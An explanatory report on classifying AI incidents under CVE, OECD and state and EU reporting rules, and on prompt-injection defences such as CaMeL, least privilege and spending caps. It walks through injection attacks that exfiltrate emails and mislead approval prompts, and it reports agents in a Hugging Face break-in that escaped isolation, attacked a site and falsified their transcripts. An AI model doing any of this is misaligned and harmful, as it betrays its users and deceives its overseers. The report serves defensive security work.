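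The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sorts events by whether harm has happened or is only plausible. Under its 2024 definitions, an AI incident has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to one of these. The OECD's monitor uses software to find cases in news articles.

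In a UK AI Security Institute test, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real software project, and the maintainer refused it. The AI Incident Database could accept this as a near harm, while under the OECD's definitions it looks more like a hazard. Neither collection requires a report to identify the attacker's method or establish whether there was an attacker.

Both depend on someone publishing the event, so if a travel company pays a large search bill and tells no one, neither will include it. Their harm categories can also be incomplete, though new kinds of harm probably appear less often than new ways of attacking a model.

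### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

A flaw in a product can get a CVE number before anyone has been harmed. Several hundred organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An organisation may not decide a case solely because the technology is AI.

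Several of the rules affect AI flaws:

- Getting past a defence that is imperfect by nature normally doesn't count. Most jailbreaks that slip past a guard model would fail on this rule.
- Using up resources by brute force normally doesn't count either, but a product's failure to include common defences may. An agent sold without any spending limit could qualify.
- Insecure default settings should count. If OpenClaw's control panels had been open to the internet by default, that would probably have been a vulnerability, but not if users had knowingly opened them.
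- Products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, which excludes an agent that a company built for its own staff.

The CVE rules favour inclusion in doubtful cases. If an organisation can't decide whether an issue is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops about such issues, the CVE Program must consider changing its rules. Few security lists have rules like these, which set a default for cases that don't fit and require the program to learn from them.

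AI-specific guidance has taken longer. A working group formed in August 2024 was still clarifying the programme's position the following January, according to CVE Board minutes (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook, and it told the Board that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem?*, describes an early conclusion that a prompt injection generally shouldn't receive a CVE number if it only gets past a detector, but can if it exposes personal data.

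NVIDIA goes further and argues that CVE numbers should generally not apply to models. Its engineers divide the proposed cases into flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour such as bias or memorised data. They think only the software flaws suit a CVE. The argument is convincing where an application can be patched, but customers would have no shared name for a weakness that affects every application built on one model.

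Prompt injection flaws sometimes get a CVE number, as EchoLeak did and as did a flaw in the software platform GitLab, which CIRCL lists under CWE-1427. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour from its CVE policy, though people can report them through separate channels. It also generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, whereas Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it fixed the flaw on its servers. Whether such a flaw enters the public record can therefore depend on which company's product it affects.

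### Flaws that don't qualify

Someone who finds a flaw that doesn't qualify can still tell the vendor, if the vendor accepts reports. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 48 mentioned AI in their policies. The share of policies that accepted each kind of problem varied widely:

| Problem | Treated as in scope |
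|---|---:|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

These percentages must describe only the policies that take a position, since fewer than a fifth of the 264 vendors mention AI. Across all the vendors, the chance of having a jailbreak report accepted is therefore lower than 27%.

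Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database and found that most real incidents involved unsafe content, which fewer than half of the policies covered. A vendor may have good reasons to exclude it. A security team can't patch every rude or false answer, and a reward for each one would attract thousands of reports. But a vendor that rules these reports out of scope should tell people where else to send them, as OpenAI does, or they may go unrecorded.

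Keller advises companies to keep their own register of AI weaknesses that have no CVE number, and to map each one to OWASP or ATLAS. Keeping a register is good advice, but the mapping should be optional, because a required field would again force companies to put some weaknesses in categories that don't fit.

### Three legal definitions of a reportable incident

Laws add deadlines that a company can't set for itself. Three define which AI incidents a developer has to report:

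| Law | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", of four kinds | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", with four kinds of outcome | Without undue delay for the most capable general-purpose models; usually 15 days for high-risk systems |

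SB 53 defines four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

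The EU's four outcomes are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system can cause them directly or indirectly.

All three are closed lists. In California, a developer's report must include the reasons the event qualifies, so a developer whose incident matches none of the four kinds has no reasons to give.

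### Would the Hugging Face break-in count?

All three laws are hard to apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The definitions above are law, but the readings below are interpretations that do not come from a court or regulator.

Under SB 53, the first three kinds of incident seem not to apply, since nothing in the investigation by Wijk and colleagues suggests deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agents, but the law covers that only if someone is hurt. The fourth kind comes closer to applying, because the agents got around their isolation and some falsified entries in their transcripts. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so it was probably not "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. Whether this kind applies depends mainly on whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. There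 is evidence that it did, since hundreds of agents cooperated on an unauthorised attack, although the small scale of the falsification counts against this.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. After a similar break-in in 2027, a company would face the same question as in California and have 72 hours to answer it. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have fitted better, because it listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". That version still required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't require a company to show deception.

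In the EU, whether the break-in must be reported depends on the damage. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure in the legal sense, but the break-in could count as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights if the agents reached users' personal data. If the model was not yet on the EU market, an exclusion for research and testing before release might apply. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, applies more directly. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and lists cyberattacks among them.

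It can therefore be unclear whether even one of the most important AI incidents of a year must be reported. The legislators had reason to set a high bar, since an office that receives a report of every odd chatbot answer will overlook the serious cases. But a threshold based on deaths and billions in damage also excludes early warnings. A developer who is unsure whether an event qualifies can report it anyway, much as the CVE rules recommend for doubtful flaws.

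### A triage procedure for unclassified incidents

The guidance and Verizon's experience suggest a procedure that a company can follow before it knows what kind of incident it has.

1. **Contain by effect.** The responder asks what is happening (money going out, data leaving, a system changing) and stops that. Speed matters because, as Microsoft points out, a gap in a safety classifier can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a person sees the first. Severity also follows the effect, for example the cost per hour.

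2. **Keep the evidence.** The Coalition for Secure AI wants forensic copies made before containment, which conflicts with acting fast. The order can depend on the step. Cutting an agent off from its tools destroys little, so it can come first, but resetting its memory has to wait for a copy. Staff should save the prompts, settings, tool calls and exact outputs, because a model may answer differently when they try again.

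3. **Record the case without a category.** It gets a number, an owner and a plain description: which system, what it did, with whose permissions, what the effect was and how someone noticed. A separate field gives the reason for the missing category, either "nobody has looked", "too little information" or "nothing fits". Someone also checks the legal deadlines on the first day, since they don't wait for a label.

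4. **Review the pile on a set date.** Once a month, say, a named person sorts the unclassified cases by system, action and effect. Two that match get a provisional name and a short playbook. NIST, by comparison, will look at its "Not Scheduled" vulnerabilities only as resources allow, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so a record there may never get a second reading.

At the travel company, the engineer on call would cut off the search service on Friday night, save the conversation, and open case 41 with the effect "search spending, $1,800 an hour" and the reason "nothing fits". When the second billing attack arrived in the spring, another analyst would open it as case 58. The two cases would appear next to each other at the next review because they have the same entry under "effect".

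## Which defences work without recognising the type of attack?

Responders can contain an incident based on its effects even if nobody can name the attack, and developers can build similar limits into a system in advance. A guard model has to recognise an attack to block it, but withholding a permission or capping spending restricts what a model can do after an attacker has fooled it, whatever method the attacker used.

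OWASP's main advice in 2026 was to limit the damage a fooled model can do. According to Cyber Security News, project leads Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros want engineers to harden the application around the model instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. For prompt injection, Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs can go.

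In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this approach. They tested ten defences against injections hidden in outside text, using software that kept rewriting each attack based only on whether earlier versions had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard blocked all the original attacks, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the original attacks, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, held up against the rewritten ones. Ma and colleagues point out that this kind of defence doesn't have to recognise an injection, but it does need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

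### An email assistant with broad and narrow permissions

Least privilege is an old security rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For agents, OWASP recommends minimising the number of tools, what each tool can do, and what it is permitted to access.

Suppose a manager at the travel company asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's 40 emails and draft replies. One email makes the model start working for its sender, a stranger. The email contains no hidden instruction, the guard model lets it through, and the attack fits no listed category.

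With broad permissions, the assistant can search the whole mailbox, send email to anyone and delete messages. It finds 60 hotel contracts, sends them to the stranger and deletes the sent copies. The manager gets an ordinary summary of 40 emails and notices nothing.

With narrow permissions, the assistant can only read that morning's emails and save drafts. The model tries to search for contracts, but it has no tool for that, so the software that runs its tools blocks the call and logs it. An alert on blocked calls would warn the security team without identifying the type of attack. The attacker could still get the model to put details from the other 39 emails into a draft to the stranger, which the manager might send without reading closely, or to write in the summary that a hotel has changed its bank account.

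The narrow version is safer but less useful. If the manager asks what the company paid for rooms last year, the assistant can't answer until someone gives it access to older emails.

How the developer enforces permissions also matters. Some coding agents check each command against a list of forbidden ones, which can be incomplete in the same way as a list of attacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a March 2026 fault in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which checked only the first command against the list when a line joined several together. An agent can also get around such a list by reading a forbidden file from inside a short Python program. Zhou and colleagues instead give the agent a token for each folder it may use, and their file tools accept nothing else, so the agent cannot name a file outside those folders.

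### Six patterns for building agents

The assistant with narrow permissions can still mix a stranger's text with everything else it reads. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to approach this:

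| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Get a permitted action chosen wrongly, through the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get one document misjudged |
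| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside text | Change what the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before the program handles outside data | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

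The travel company could adapt map-reduce by summarising each email in a separate model call and joining the summaries with ordinary software. The stranger's email could then affect only its own summary and draft, so it couldn't cause the other 39 emails to leak. But a draft could no longer use information from another email, even when the manager wanted it to.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can be reliably secure. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

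### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, writes a program before reading any outside data. It develops the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting:

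1. A "privileged" model, which sees the user's request but no outside data, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and extracts an address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it with where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees it.
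5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

If a chat message tells the agent to forward every file, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the message can't add one. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to extract the wrong address, and only the policy can prevent that, for example by refusing any address taken from a chat message. But it would then refuse Bob's real address too, and the user would have to supply it.

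### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, chat and travel accounts, along with injected attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests support the security claim but show a much larger loss of usefulness. The table includes results from *SecureClaw* (2026) and from Zhou and colleagues, who tested four models on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' own system, checks a program's data types before running it and rejects the program if they break the rules. It also lets the agent read data between steps.

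| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All of AgentDojo (*SecureClaw*) | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Slack tasks (Zhou and colleagues) | CaMeL without policies | 0 | 13 to 17 of 21 |
| Slack tasks | CaMeL with policies | 0 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| Slack tasks | ELBA without policies | 0 | 14 to 18 of 21 |
| Slack tasks | ELBA with policies | 0 | 8 to 10 of 21 |

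On the Slack tasks, most of CaMeL's loss came from its policies. *SecureClaw* reports that its own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks and let few attacks succeed. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, who had more reason to tune their own systems.

No attack succeeded in the Slack tests even without policies, so those results can't show whether the policies were necessary. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed ELBA so that any model that read an attack had to carry it out. This directly tests OWASP's assumption that someone will fool the model. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the forced attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model did, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

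CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent got a list of job applicants from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The summary included an attacker's instruction from the database. The first two agents had treated it as data, but the notification agent received it as part of its own instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately.

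On a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools between several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may shrink as models improve.

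### A new attack on existing defences

All these tests used attacks that CaMeL's developers had in mind. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an unlisted attack. Its attacks make the agent mistake an outsider's text for facts from its own tools, such as the name of an email's sender, rather than giving it an instruction. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information.

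| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a guard model | 50.0% | – |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | – |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of data | 0% | 36.5% |

The guard model detected none of the 108 attacks, although it detected 35% of a set of ordinary injections. CaMeL without policies stopped only some of them, because fixing the agent's steps in advance doesn't ensure that the data used in them is true. The strict version stopped them all, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many tasks. That might be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but Progent looks like the better compromise for one that books meeting rooms.

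The 0% result also depended on Choi and colleagues extending CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer. In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because a programming mistake removed the labels from some untrusted data.

### Asking a person first

An agent can also ask a person for approval before it sends an email, makes a payment or deletes a file. The person doesn't need to recognise the type of attack but must notice that something is wrong. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. They also advise against exempting emails to the user's coworkers from approval, since an attacker may want a coworker to approve a request or ignore a warning.

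People often have to rely on the agent's explanation of what it is about to do. Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents that asked for approval before adding a stranger's code to a project. The agents based their explanations on the attacker's false data, so the malicious code looked safe. The user could have caught the attack only by checking the code without the agent's help.

People might review approval requests more carefully if they received fewer of them. Fides, a system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data much as CaMeL does, so it can ask for approval only when a tool call fails a policy check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that a basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as agents with such checks to complete the same share of tasks.

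### Caps on spending and repeated calls

Separating instructions from data would not have stopped the fare-search attack, because the user had asked for the repeated searches. CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, and each search was harmless on its own. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check rules about a whole plan before it starts, such as a rule that the agent must eventually close every security ticket it opens. But their method doesn't count how many times a loop runs, so a limit on searches has to apply while the agent is running.

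OWASP recommends a quota on the number of requests from each source. That alone wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker needed only one request. The company would have had to limit the agent's outgoing calls. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes limits on both incoming requests and outgoing calls among its patterns for agents, along with circuit breakers, which stop an agent from calling a service that is failing.

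At five cents a search, a limit of 200 searches per request would have held the attacker's request to $10. The attacker could send more requests from other accounts, so the company also needs a limit for the whole agent. With a cap of $500 a day, an attack costing $1,800 an hour would reach the limit in about 17 minutes. Friday evening to Monday morning includes parts of four days, so the weekend's bill would be at most $2,000 instead of $108,000. However, an attacker can use up the daily cap and leave every other customer without the agent until midnight, though the limit per request makes that harder.

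### Answers that are false but plausible

Restricting an agent's actions does little to protect someone who believes a false answer. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested its policies on AgentDojo, the attacks that still succeeded affected the agent's final text, which the policies didn't check. The email summary with the hotel's new bank account is a similar case, because the manager could send the company's money to that account even though the assistant has no access to the money.

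False answers can also cause harm when there is no attacker and no person believes them. Invicti notes that companies now use model outputs to authorise actions and direct other agents, so a wrong answer can cause a wrong action in another system. The travel company could require a phone call to a known number before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. This check would work whether the false details came from an attack, a mistake by the model or a forged letter, but someone has to anticipate each kind of decision that needs one.

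### Is it easier to list effects than attacks?

All these defences depend on a list of what the company wants to protect and what the agent may do, and that list can also be incomplete. Zhou and colleagues claim only that ELBA misses no attacks "relative to the enforced policy", so it would allow any harm the policy left out. The travel company protected its customers' data but hadn't thought to protect its search budget.

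The effects of an attack are probably easier to list than the methods attackers invent, because the effects depend on which tools the developer gives the agent. The email agent in the benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues has nine tools, and a developer could work out what damage each could do in an afternoon. The developer would also need to revise the list only when the agent changes or the company has something new to protect, not whenever someone finds a new way to fool a model.

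Gaps in a list of permitted actions are also easier to notice than gaps in a list of forbidden ones. If the developer forgets to permit something, the agent refuses to do it and a user complains, whereas an attack missing from a list may prompt no complaint.

But the list is short only if each tool has a clear and limited effect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy about clicks gives little protection. They adapted CaMeL by having the model write programs with an average of 40 branches for situations it might meet, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of the best models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.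 An attacker couldn't add new steps, but could use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a harmful branch.

Agents that run shell commands present a similar problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent on such agents and found that neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable figures. These results apply only to the simplified versions, but they suggest that a defence designed for a few specific tools doesn't transfer easily to a tool that can do almost anything.

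Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that may only search for files and move them, but could still move confidential files to a public drive. A developer also can't write a narrow list of permitted actions for a task that the user hasn't specified. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the outside text, as in a request to do whatever an email asks.

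For an agent with a few specific tools, listing permitted actions is therefore easier than listing attacks, and users will discover many of the mistakes in that list. For an agent that controls a whole computer, the possible effects are nearly as hard to list as the possible attacks. The travel company's customer agent only needs to search for fares and answer questions, so its developers have no reason to give it a shell.
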